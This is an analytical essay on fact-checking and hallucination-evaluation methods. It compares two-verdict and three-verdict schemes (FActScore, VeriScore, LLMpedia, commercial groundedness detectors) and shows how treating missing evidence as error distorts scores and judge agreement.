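FEVER's claims are single sentences, but a chatbot's answer may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized scoring such answers by splitting them into claims, retrieving evidence for each, and checking each claim against its evidence. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", removed the irrelevant ones, and marked the rest "supported" or "not-supported" by Wikipedia. The score is the share of these remaining facts marked "supported", and the version of ChatGPT available then scored 58%.

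Min, Krishna and colleagues examined 30 "not-supported" claims from Perplexity, a system that searches the web. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. The researchers classed another seven as "page-level contradictions", but in their examples the pages do not mention the claim. One example was that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, although neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. A film's page would probably name a notable cast member, so the omission is some evidence against the first claim. The lack of any mention of donations is weaker evidence against the second, because few people would expect Wikipedia to record every actor's donations. The remaining ten claims were mostly subjective statements and annotators' mistakes.

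Min, Krishna and colleagues define their score relative to a chosen source and reject measuring against a single global truth. Yet they conclude from the scores that commercial models are "riddled with errors". With only two labels, supported and unsupported, they cannot tell how many of the unsupported claims were errors. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became more obscure. It may have invented more about them, but Wikipedia probably also says less about them, and the score cannot separate the two effects.

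In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a checker that uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia but keeps the same two verdicts. Searching the web increases coverage but requires an extra step. A checker that already has the right Wikipedia article can verify "His notable film credits include *The Game*", but a search query has to name the person, so SAFE rewrites vague claims before searching.

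*FactAlign* (2024) describes another experiment that replaced Google with Wikipedia. Between the two versions, the correlation was 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported claims. The paper concludes that the change made very little difference. But if the Wikipedia version had found twice as many unsupported claims in every answer, the correlation would still have been perfect. The figures therefore suggest that either source can be used to rank answers, but they do not show that both give similar rates of unsupported claims.

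In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) tried to extend the method to texts other than biographies. Their checker, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and searches Google for each one. It ignores sentences such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", which a checker that extracts everything may count against the writer. Search results may support a claim, contradict it or leave it open, so Song and colleagues defined three verdicts. The third, "inconclusive", applies both when the results don't address the claim and when they conflict.

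Three annotators then applied these definitions to 320 claims. They found 176 supported and 9 contradicted. Another 128 had some part that the results did not address, and 7 had conflicting results. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported" for all later experiments. They had also tried a prompt with three verdicts, but the models performed worse with it.

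The same label covered very different shares of contradicted claims in the two evaluations. Of the 144 claims in the merged group, only 9, or about 6%, were contradicted, and the sources did not address the others. In the FActScore sample, direct contradictions made up 13 of 30, or 43%. The gap may have several causes, including the kinds of claims and the use of short search snippets instead of whole Wikipedia pages.

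More searching did not help much. Song and colleagues read the full web pages behind the snippets for 15 inconclusive claims, and this confirmed one of them. Two others were too vague to check, and further searches on the remaining 12 produced only one weak contradiction. The researchers concluded that their system could hardly tell whether an unsupported claim was hallucinated.

A claim with several parts can meet VeriScore's definitions of both "contradicted" and "inconclusive" if the evidence contradicts one part and does not mention another. Under AVeriTeC's guidelines, such a claim is "refuted". This is correct, because a statement that joins two parts with "and" is false if either part is false.

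The models inside these three checkers are long out of date, but researchers have mostly kept the basic design, including the labels. *OpenFActScore* (2025) reimplements FActScore with open models and keeps its formula. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore and keeps two verdicts. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the judge, and equates a high share of supported claims with "minimal hallucination". *TRUE* (2022) reduces the older FEVER data to two labels by counting both "refuted" and "not enough information" as inconsistent with the evidence.

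Other recent work keeps three verdicts and treats each differently. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rewrite 51 research papers from short summaries, tables and figures. A judge then marked each claim in the new version as supported by the original paper, neutral or contradictory. Under the judge's instructions, a claim missing from the original is not necessarily contradictory. A second model, with access to the original's source files and code, rechecks only the contradictory claims, and the final count of hallucinations includes only serious contradictions. Limiting the recheck saves money, but it misses any contradiction that the first judge wrongly marked as neutral.

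The table shows how each system handles the four outcomes.

| System | Support only | Contradiction only | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | No separate verdict |
| AVeriTeC | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence, or refuted if the claim is very unlikely | Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking |
| FActScore | Supported | Not-supported | Not-supported | Assumed not to occur |
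| VeriScore, as defined | Supported | Contradicted | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| VeriScore, as used | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Miyai and colleagues | Supported | Contradictory | Neutral | No separate verdict |

### LLMpedia: a million articles and three verdicts

The encyclopedia project *LLMpedia* shows what a third verdict can reveal. Its judge must never count a claim as refuted merely because the sources don't mention it. Muhammed Saeed and Simon Razniewski created the encyclopedia by having language models write articles entirely from memory. Each model started with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, and the links in each article became subjects for more articles. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote about a million articles, while Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each.

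The evaluation has three steps:

1. A judge, the small model gpt-4.1-nano, extracts up to ten verifiable claims from an article.
2. The program retrieves evidence using only the name of the article's subject, so that the wording of the article cannot influence the search. One test uses the full Wikipedia article on the subject. Another uses up to three pages from a curated list of 133 websites, such as encyclopedias, government sites and scientific journals.
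3. The judge labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient".

The prompt illustrates the rule about silence with three worked examples. The program also changes a "refuted" verdict to "insufficient" if the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of the initial "refuted" verdicts, so the judge sometimes did not follow the rule despite the examples.

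Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 of gpt-5-mini's articles at random. Wikipedia had articles on 567 of the subjects, and it supported 68.4% of the claims about them, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unverifiable. (These figures total 100.1% because of rounding.) Of the 433 subjects missing from Wikipedia, 311 had usable pages on the curated websites, which supported 57.6% of the claims and refuted 0.6%.

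Wikipedia supported 85% of the claims two links away from the starting article, Vannevar Bush, and 56% of those six links away. The refuted share stayed at about 1%, while the unverifiable share rose from 14% to 43%. A checker with two verdicts would have shown only the fall in support, as FActScore did for obscure people.

Saeed and Razniewski infer that the model does not make more false statements about the more distant subjects, and that the evaluation cannot verify what the model knows. Their figures do not establish this, because the judge can refute a claim only if a source addresses it, and usually no source will address an invented detail about an obscure person. Such a claim would count as unverifiable, so the model could be inventing more without changing the share of refuted claims.

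A human annotator checked the judge's verdicts on a sample of 99 claims with Wikipedia evidence, 33 for each verdict. The annotator agreed with 88% of the "supported" verdicts, 94% of the "insufficient" ones and 82% of the "refuted" ones. In a smaller sample with evidence from the curated websites, agreement with "refuted" was 70%. Saeed and Razniewski say "refuted" verdicts are where people and the judge most often differ over whether the evidence contradicts a claim or just fails to mention it. The annotator saw the judge's verdict before answering, which may have raised all of these agreement rates.

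One of the paper's figures must be wrong. It reports that the annotator agreed with 82% of the 33 "refuted" verdicts, which is 27 claims, but also that the annotator considered only 24 of all 99 claims refuted. If 24 is right, agreement with those verdicts was at most 73%.

Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the annotator's totals for the three verdicts (37, 24 and 38) are close to 33 each. But the full results contain about 25 times as many "insufficient" verdicts as "refuted" ones. The annotator rejected two of the 33 "insufficient" verdicts. If one of those claims was really refuted, the same error rate across all the results would add about 0.9 percentage points to the refuted share, nearly doubling it. The audit is too small to rule out an error of that size.

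### One set of verdicts, two scores

*LLMpedia* defines two scores that treat the unverifiable claims differently:

- Precision = supported / (supported + refuted)
- True rate = supported / all claims

With the Wikipedia figures for gpt-5-mini, precision is 68.4 / (68.4 + 1.2), or about 98%, while the true rate is 68%. Both calculations use the same articles and verdicts. They differ by 30 points because precision excludes the claims that Wikipedia does not settle, while the true rate includes them.

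The paper itself gives a precision of 97.1%, because it calculates precision for each article and then takes the average. Suppose one article has ten supported claims, and another has one supported, one refuted and eight unverifiable. Their precisions are 100% and 50%, which average 75%. Pooling the claims from both articles gives 11/12, or 92%.

The true rate measures how much of a text Wikipedia can confirm, not how much of it is true, so it penalizes a model for adding correct details that Wikipedia lacks. Precision counts only the claims that Wikipedia confirms or contradicts, and measures the share it confirms. A model could therefore fill an article with invented claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover without lowering its precision.

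Assuming the verdicts and Wikipedia are both accurate, 68% of gpt-5-mini's claims are true if every unverifiable claim is false, about 84% if half of the unverifiable claims are true, and 99% if all of them are. Using precision to estimate the accuracy of the whole text assumes that the model is as accurate on unverifiable claims as on the others. That is probably too generous, since facts that Wikipedia omits tend to be more obscure and a model is more likely to get them wrong.

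The choice of score also affects comparisons. Saeed and Razniewski compared subjects that all three models had written about with subjects from each model's own collection. Precision was at most 1.1 points lower for the second group, but the true rate was up to 14.6 points lower. They also point out that gpt-5-mini's true rate is more than 21 points below its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Every MMLU question has an answer key, so no answer can be unverifiable, and the gap does not show that the model is wrong more often when it writes articles.

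### Wikipedia's tags

Wikipedia's editors use different tags for different faults when they review each other's writing. "Citation needed" marks a statement that needs a source but has none. "Failed verification" means an editor checked the cited source and found that it does not support the statement. "Disputed" and "dubious" mark statements whose accuracy an editor questions, whether or not they have a source.

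Each tag requires different work. "Citation needed" means someone should look for a source. "Failed verification" means someone should find a better source or reword the statement to match the existing one. "Disputed" means editors should discuss the facts on the article's talk page. A checker that labels all three kinds of statement "unsupported" doesn't show its user which of these to do.

The tags do not correspond exactly to the verdicts of AI checkers. Like the labels researchers use to test AI citations, "failed verification" concerns one particular source. It covers both a source that contradicts the statement and one that does not mention it, and another source may still confirm the statement. Readers can infer even less about truth from "citation needed", which may mean only that nobody has added a reference yet. In the Lyon office example, an editor could tag the correct opening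 date "citation needed" and a wrong one "disputed", even if neither had a source.

### The case for two verdicts

Two verdicts give a single score that is easy to calculate and compare. They also make it easier to train a judge. Annotators cannot supply evidence for a claim that has none, so Thorne and colleagues had to create training examples for a third verdict, "not enough information," by pairing claims with other Wikipedia sentences. A program trained on randomly chosen sentences recognized irrelevant evidence well. But when it was given related but uninformative sentences, the kind a real search produces, it tended to mistake them for support or refutation.

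Another argument for fewer labels is that they leave less to disagree about. The FEVER and AVeriTeC rulings on the Shakira claim differ only over whether it counts as refuted, and a checker with two verdicts would label it "not supported" under either ruling. Min, Krishna and colleagues similarly rejected a partial-support label because its definition can be subjective and lead to low agreement.

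Published figures show, however, that annotators can agree well above chance with three or more verdicts. Fleiss's kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Annotators reached 0.73 with VeriScore's three verdicts, 0.68 with FEVER's three and 0.50 with AVeriTeC's four. VeriScore's annotators were given the evidence, while the others had to find it, so the studies differed in more than the number of verdicts. For FActScore's two main labels, pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, but these raw percentages are not comparable with kappa.

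The strongest argument for using only two verdicts is that the burden of proof can rest with whoever adds a statement. Wikipedia requires anyone who adds a statement to be able to supply a reliable source for it, and lets other editors remove an unsourced statement without showing that it is false. A hospital or newspaper could reasonably apply the same rule to text from an AI system. It would then reject both contradicted and unsupported statements, so two verdicts, "supported" and "not supported", would be enough to decide what to publish.

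Two verdicts are not enough for deciding what to do next. A writer should correct a claim that a source contradicts, or find out whether the source is wrong, but may need to search elsewhere if the search found nothing. Similarly, developers may fix a gap in coverage by adding documents, but this won't stop a model from contradicting the documents it already has. Anyone with three verdicts can also merge two of them later to get a simpler score, but no one can work out from a two-verdict score how many claims were contradicted.

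Three verdicts are therefore a sensible minimum for a system whose users will correct its output or judge whether claims are true. A fourth, for conflicting evidence, is worth adding if the stored documents may disagree, such as news reports from different dates or successive revisions of a Wikipedia page. One revision supports the claim about coronavirus cases and another contradicts it, so a verdict of "insufficient" would wrongly suggest that the system had found nothing relevant.

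## Automated judges that treat missing evidence as error

A third verdict is useful only if the judge applies it correctly. Many judges don't, because their prompts or training lead them to mark anything missing from the evidence as an error.

The problem often arises when researchers test hallucination detectors, programs that try to pick out false answers. They take questions with short reference answers, have a language model answer them, and label each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with the reference. They then measure how well the detector predicts those labels. The reference can be a single word, such as "Melbourne" for a question about which city the River Yarra flows through. A model answered that it flows through Melbourne, "which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria". The addition is true, but a judge that looks for it in the reference won't find it.

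Valjakka and colleagues measured how often this misleads automated judges. An answer fails their faithfulness test if it makes any claim that the reference doesn't support, but it fails their factual-correctness test only if it contradicts the reference or includes a false specific detail. For the Yarra question, "Melbourne" passes both tests, while "Sydney" and "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" fail both. "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria" fails only the faithfulness test. An answer can pass the factual-correctness test without being right, as "I am not sure" does, because it states nothing false.

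### Seven judges and 900 answers

The study used 300 questions, about 100 each from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question. One annotator labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness and marked 401 as hallucinated, consulting Wikipedia and other public sources where the reference did not settle a detail. A second annotator independently labeled 300 of the answers.

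Seven language models then judged the same answers. A strict prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and prohibited the use of outside knowledge. A factual prompt counted only contradictions and false specific details as hallucinations, and specified that absence from the reference is not contradiction.

The researchers compared each judge with the first annotator using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

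κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters when a judge gives almost every answer the same label. With the strict prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked 297 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinated, while the annotator marked 153. They agreed on 156 answers, or 52%. But labels assigned at random at these same rates would agree about 51% of the time (0.99 × 0.51 + 0.01 × 0.49), so kappa is only 0.021. The two annotators agreed on 90% of their shared answers, for a kappa of 0.808.

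With the factual prompt, GPT-5.4's kappa rose to 0.619 on Mistral's answers, from 0.306 to 0.779 on Llama's, and from 0.240 to 0.766 on Gemma's. According to the strict labels, Mistral hallucinated in 99% of its answers, compared with 51% according to the annotator.

The table totals the errors across all three answering models. A false alarm is an answer the judge marked as hallucinated but the annotator accepted (out of 499), and a miss is the reverse (out of 401).

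| Judge | False alarms, strict prompt | Misses, strict prompt | False alarms, factual prompt | Misses, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 61 | 51 | 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 48 | 95 | 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

The factual prompt reduced false alarms for every judge but increased misses. The prompt gave the judges no documents beyond the reference, so they had to rely on memory to decide whether an added detail was true. This may explain some of the misses.

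Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less than GPT-5.4. Its kappa rose from 0.712 to 0.764 on Llama's answers, from 0.740 to 0.764 on Gemma's and from 0.693 to 0.706 on Mistral's. It seems to have accepted true additions even when the prompt prohibited them. This brought its judgments closer to the annotator's, but GPT-5.4 may simply have followed the strict prompt more literally, so the result doesn't make Claude the better judge in general. The study has no human labels for faithfulness that could settle this, but it does show that two capable models can apply the same definition of hallucination very differently.

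Llama-3-8B made the opposite error. With the factual prompt, it missed 260 of the 401 hallucinated answers, including 117 of Mistral's 153. Yet it had passed all six simple test cases the researchers used to check whether the judges could follow that prompt, including a correct answer with a true addition. A developer who tried the prompt on a few easy examples would not have noticed the problem.

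The factual prompt was also longer than the strict one and presented its rules as a series of questions. To test whether this format caused the improvement, Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a short version of the factual prompt and a long version of the strict one. Over all 900 answers, kappa was 0.714 for the short factual prompt and 0.739 for the long one. For the strict criterion, the longer format lowered kappa from 0.409 to 0.305. The criterion therefore mattered far more than the format. *LLMpedia* also distinguishes missing evidence from error, with a rule that a judge may not treat silence as refutation.

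Another experiment tested whether additions to the answers were causing the false alarms. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything but the core answer, without changing or adding a word. Human checkers rejected two of the shortened answers. The other 138 fell from an average of 48 words to 16. Using the strict prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). It flagged the Yarra answer only in the original version. Some of the deleted text was hardly factual, such as advice to keep an old dog's training sessions short. The additions therefore caused more than half of the false alarms on the original answers, but GPT-5-mini flagged 28 answers both with and without them.

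These results come from short references and fairly short answers, which the researchers cut off at 96 or 128 tokens (words or parts of words). With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A chatbot's answers are often much longer, so the factual prompt may work less well on them.

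### Word overlap and entailment scores

Some researchers label answers with a formula instead of a language-model judge. Valjakka and colleagues list four earlier detector studies that used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, and counted answers as correct if they scored above 0.3 or 0.5. The score is usually twice the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, divided by their combined length. The Yarra answer has 19 words and shares one with its one-word reference, so it scores 2 × 1 / (19 + 1) = 0.1. Under either cut-off, this correct answer would count as a hallucination. The problem is smaller when models answer in a few words.

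On the 900 answers, cut-offs between 0.03 and 0.07 best matched the annotator. Even with those cut-offs, ROUGE-L's kappa never exceeded 0.49, and most of its errors were misses. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves, did about as well.

An entailment model seems better suited to the task. It takes a premise and a hypothesis, here the reference and the answer, and estimates how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis. A model with three outputs gives a probability for entailment (e), for contradiction (k) and for neither, which researchers call neutral (n). The three add up to 1, so

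1 − e = n + k

The entailment (e), neutral (n) and contradiction (k) scores sum to 1, so a low e shows that n + k is high, but not which of the two is high. Suppose an answer that adds a true claim missing from the source gets e = 0.05, n = 0.93 and k = 0.02, and an answer that the source contradicts gets e = 0.05, n = 0.02 and k = 0.93. A judge that uses only e will treat the two answers alike, whatever the cut-off.

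Valjakka and colleagues tested an entailment model based on T5-11B and marked an answer as hallucinated if its entailment score was below 0.5. The model flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted and missed only 6 of the other 401. For each answering model, 98% to 99% of the entailment model's errors were false alarms. Kappa was between 0.025 and 0.053. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 raised kappa to between 0.22 and 0.40, still well below that of the better language-model judges. One reason may be that a one-word premise entails very little, since "Melbourne" does not strictly imply that the Yarra flows through Melbourne.

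A developer could fix part of this by reporting k separately, provided the model was trained on three labels. A model trained on only two, as in the version of FEVER in *TRUE*, has no separate probability for contradiction. Even a perfect model with three outputs could not identify every false answer. The reference "Melbourne" doesn't include the state, so the model would label both the true addition that the city is in Victoria and the false addition that it is in Queensland as neutral.

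### What commercial detectors return

Cloud companies sell judges of this kind as groundedness detectors. A developer supplies an answer and source texts, and the service checks how well the texts support the answer. The table compares services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

| Service | If the source contradicts a claim | If the source leaves the claim open |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure groundedness detection | "Ungrounded" | "Ungrounded" |
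| Google check grounding | No citation and a lower support score | No citation and a lower support score |
| Amazon Bedrock contextual grounding check | Lower grounding score | Lower grounding score |
| Amazon Bedrock Automated Reasoning checks | "Invalid" | "Satisfiable" |

Azure's detector may distinguish claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't address, but omit that distinction from its results. Microsoft said in a 2024 post that the underlying model rates each claim as entailed by the source, refuted by it, or neutral. But the response format in a late-2024 version of Microsoft's quick-start guide has fields only for whether the text is ungrounded, how much of it is, and which parts. In one Microsoft example, the text dates the Battle of Hastings to 1065 and the source gives 1066. The service labels the wrong date "ungrounded", the same label it would use for a date the source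 never mentions. A slower mode adds a written explanation that may reveal the difference, but a program would have to interpret that text to use it.

Google's check gives every claim a list of supporting citations and, if the developer asks, a score. Google Cloud's *Method*, the technical reference for the service, mentions "anti-citations", presumably passages that contradict a claim, but the service's response has no field for them. The overall support score is a rough estimate of the share of claims that the sources support. Google Cloud's example answer about *Titanic*, in which one of the two sentences wrongly names Brad Pitt, scores 0.54. It could score about the same if that sentence were true but missing from the sources.

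Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, includes a contextual grounding check that scores responses against a source. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, any new information in a response counts as ungrounded. If the developer sets a threshold of 0.7, the service treats responses with lower scores as hallucinations and can block them. The guide's examples use a bank's list of fees. One ungrounded answer gives 23.99% as the transaction charge for a credit card, but the list gives that figure for late payments. Another quotes a fee for a brokerage account, which the list does not mention. The first answer misreads the source and the second has no source, but the fields in AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* include only a score, a threshold and the action taken, so they don't show which fault occurred.

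Amazon also offers a tool that separates unsupported claims from false ones. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a developer first creates a policy, a set of formal logic rules that represent, for example, a company's business rules. The tool then compares claims with the policy. The possible findings listed in AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* include "valid" if the rules imply the claim, "invalid" if they contradict it, and "satisfiable" if they allow it without implying it. Another finding, "impossible", means that the premises contradict one another, so no valid conclusion follows. The tool can also abstain by returning "translation ambiguous" if it isn't confident enough about how to turn the text into logic, as AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* describes. Someone must put the rules into formal logic and check them, which is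 practical for a refund policy but hardly for a collection of news articles.

### Where strict judging is justified

Valjakka and colleagues point out that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and RAG, and they do not object to strict judging in general. A reader of a summary wants to know what the document says. If a summary of a medical report adds a true fact about a drug, the reader may think the fact came from the report.

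The case is similar for company policy. A bank sets its own fees, so its fee list is the authority on them, and a chatbot that quotes an unlisted fee could commit the bank to a fee it never set. A judge would also have trouble applying the factual criterion here. Its training data may include the fact that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, but it can get a bank's internal rules only from the bank's documents.

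Strict judging also makes sense if accepting a false statement does much more harm than rejecting a true one. In the 900-answer study, the strict prompt reduced GPT-5.4's misses by 43 but added 305 false alarms. For a similar mix of answers, it would be the better choice if one miss did more harm than about seven false alarms. A hospital might accept that trade-off, but a general-purpose chatbot that rejected three-quarters of its acceptable answers would be of little use.

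All of these are reasons to withhold a claim or send it to a person for review, but they don't justify calling the claim false unless the source is also complete on the subject. If a bank's list covers every fee on checking accounts, the bank charges no checking fee that isn't on it. The list can't rule out a brokerage fee, even though the bank sets those fees too, because it doesn't cover brokerage accounts. A trivia answer key is even less likely to be complete, since its writers meant to record only enough to recognize a right answer.

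A judge can also be stricter than the faithfulness criterion requires. Bedrock's contextual grounding check has two versions, Classic and Standard. Classic, the default, lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. The bank's list gives a monthly fee of $10 for a checking account, which supports the claim that the account costs $120 a year, but Classic may mark that claim down. AWS recommends Standard for responses that include reasoning.

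Finally, an authoritative source can be out of date. Azure's detector can optionally rewrite ungrounded text to match the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the chatbot answers 5%, but the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service marks 5% as ungrounded and changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%", without the date. The source doesn't contradict the original answer unless the customer is asking about July 2024. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the service has replaced a true answer with a false one.

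## How evidence that exists fails to reach the verdict

A checking system can return "not enough information" about a claim even when its store contains the evidence to settle it. The error can occur at the judge or at another step. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, saved the output of every step of a fact-checking program to see where each claim's evidence was lost.

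One of their claims, taken from FEVER, is that Labor Day is incapable of honoring the contributions workers have made to the country's prosperity. The claim is false, and the program could have lost the evidence against it at five stages:

1. The store may not contain the evidence. Here it did, in a Wikipedia sentence that describes the holiday as honoring exactly these contributions.
2. The search may not fetch it. The program collects up to 40 candidate passages, and the sentence was among them.
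3. The program may drop it when choosing which candidates the judge will read, at most eight. It kept the sentence.
4. The judge may misread it. In its written reasoning, the judge concluded that the claim was refuted, and it marked the sentence as refuting the claim. But in the field for the verdict it entered "supported".
5. A validation rule, which checks the judge's reply, may overrule the verdict. One rule accepts "supported" only if the judge has marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. The judge had marked none, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough information".

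Someone who saw only the final verdict might have added documents to the store or paid for more searches. Neither would have helped.

### Errors with the evidence in front of the judge

Pavlíček and colleagues used Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to judge 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a sequel with claims written to mislead checkers) and 100 from AVeriTeC. They first checked the claims against small stores of the evidence the datasets' annotators had used. The FEVER store had 46 passages, the FEVER 2.0 store had 52, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of one to ten questions with answers. Almost any search would succeed in such small stores, so the remaining errors had to come mostly from stages after the search.

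Annotators had recorded evidence for 228 of the claims. A single search combining word matching with vector similarity gave the judge all of that evidence for 226 of them. The program still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and the judge had the complete evidence in 56 of these cases. The most common error was an unnecessary abstention. Of the claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted, 34 ended as "not enough information", and the judge had complete evidence for 33 of those. The judge abstained in 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18 it gave a different verdict, which a rule then changed to "not enough information".

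Ten of the 18 overturned verdicts had been right, and one rule was responsible for seven of those ten. The rule sends any claim that seems to report what someone said to a model for review, and it finds such claims by searching for words such as "said" and "declared". A claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date triggered it, as did one about the share of Nigerian revenue that "goes to states". The other eight overturned verdicts were already wrong, including five in which the judge's reasoning and verdict disagreed, as with Labor Day. In all five, taking the verdict from the judge's own marks on the passages would have given the right answer, but a rule that can only abstain makes no use of those marks.

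Over all 293 claims, the rules made ten correct verdicts wrong and corrected five wrong ones. Most of the damage was on AVeriTeC, where they lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, slightly below the 66% from always answering "refuted". The program returned "not enough information" for 30 AVeriTeC claims, but annotators had given that label to only six of them and had marked 19 as refuted.

The judge's 15 abstentions are harder to assess. Pavlíček and colleagues had the AI model Claude propose reasons for them, and nobody independently validated its categories. In one case, a passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, and the judge did not treat this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. That seems correct, since a film can be both. Similarly, under FEVER's guidelines, evidence that someone is an actor does not refute the claim that they are a lawyer. In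 four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced the claim to satire or fabricated news, and the judge gave the reason that this did not address the event itself. Another four cases required a further step, such as dividing two stated numbers to check a percentage. "Complete evidence" therefore means the evidence the annotators relied on, which does not always strictly imply their label.

Other judges abstained too. Given identical passages, ten models from eight families each returned "not enough information" for 17 to 82 of the 215 claims marked as supported or refuted. The 9-billion-parameter model abstained least often, and larger models in the same family abstained more. Of the 476 abstentions, 391 were the judges' own verdicts and 85 came from rules. But Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages in this test were complete, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

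### False claims that no document contradicts

For many false claims, a search for contradicting evidence would fail even in a complete collection of sources. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) examined how the fact-checking organizations PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false claims. The fact-checkers relied on evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. They showed that the reasoning behind the claim was wrong in 35 cases, and traced the claim to a source that was not credible, such as a satirical article, in 14. They rejected five claims because no trusted evidence supported them, and one on the word of experts.

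One false claim was that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Fact-checkers refuted it by showing that it depended on a false premise, that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Before they took up the claim, no one would have had a reason to write that making the vaccine would not kill sharks. A program that searches for text similar to the claim may find an accurate page about squalene, but that page won't show that the claim depends on the vaccines using squalene.

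Benchmarks can hide this problem if their evidence includes fact-checkers' published conclusions. Glockner and colleagues found such leaked conclusions for about 70% of 16,244 misinformation claims in MultiFC, a dataset that pairs claims from 26 fact-checking sites with Google search results as evidence. A small language model trained on the dataset correctly labeled 59% of the PolitiFact claims whose evidence contained a leak and 26% of those whose evidence did not. A system that checks a new claim has no published conclusion to find, so "not enough information" may accurately describe the documents, even though a person who investigated the claim's origin could show that it is baseless.

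### From fifty passages to twenty million

Pavlíček and colleagues then checked the same 293 claims against full collections, with the same model and the same limits on what it could read. They used about 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the two FEVER datasets and about 55 million passages from archived web pages for AVeriTeC. Accuracy with a single search fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0, and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC.

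The table shows the stage at which the annotators' evidence was first missing, for every error on a claim that had such evidence.

| Where the evidence was | Errors, small stores | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store, but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieved, but dropped in selection | 2 | 3 |
| In front of the judge, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
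| Unknown, because the program failed to finish | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

All 37 errors in the first row are AVeriTeC claims for which the archive lacked a page that the annotators had cited. The missing pages may not have caused the errors, because other pages may contain the same facts. The program was right about 23 of the 60 claims with a missing cited page. The two columns also count AVeriTeC evidence differently. The small stores held the annotators' written answers. For the full collections, the researchers could check only whether some passage from each cited page had arrived, and that passage might not have been the relevant one.

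The program was less accurate with all of Wikipedia than with the small stores, and almost all of the loss came from claims that annotators had labeled "not enough information". On claims with evidence, it made 27 errors in each condition. Of the 65 claims labeled "not enough information", it got 49 right with the small stores but only 14 with Wikipedia, where nearly all of its errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". For 39 of the 65, the small store contained nothing on the subject, which made abstaining easy. Wikipedia has pages on these subjects, and the judge apparently mistook related text for evidence.

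Some of the new verdicts may have been right. FEVER's annotators searched only briefly, so Wikipedia may contain evidence that settles claims they left open. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check this. But FEVER's creators found few wrong labels when they rechecked a sample, so missed evidence probably explains only a small part of the change.

### Recognizing that the evidence is not enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if there is a plausible answer given the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so an outdated page can be sufficient. For a claim, the equivalent is evidence that either supports or contradicts it.

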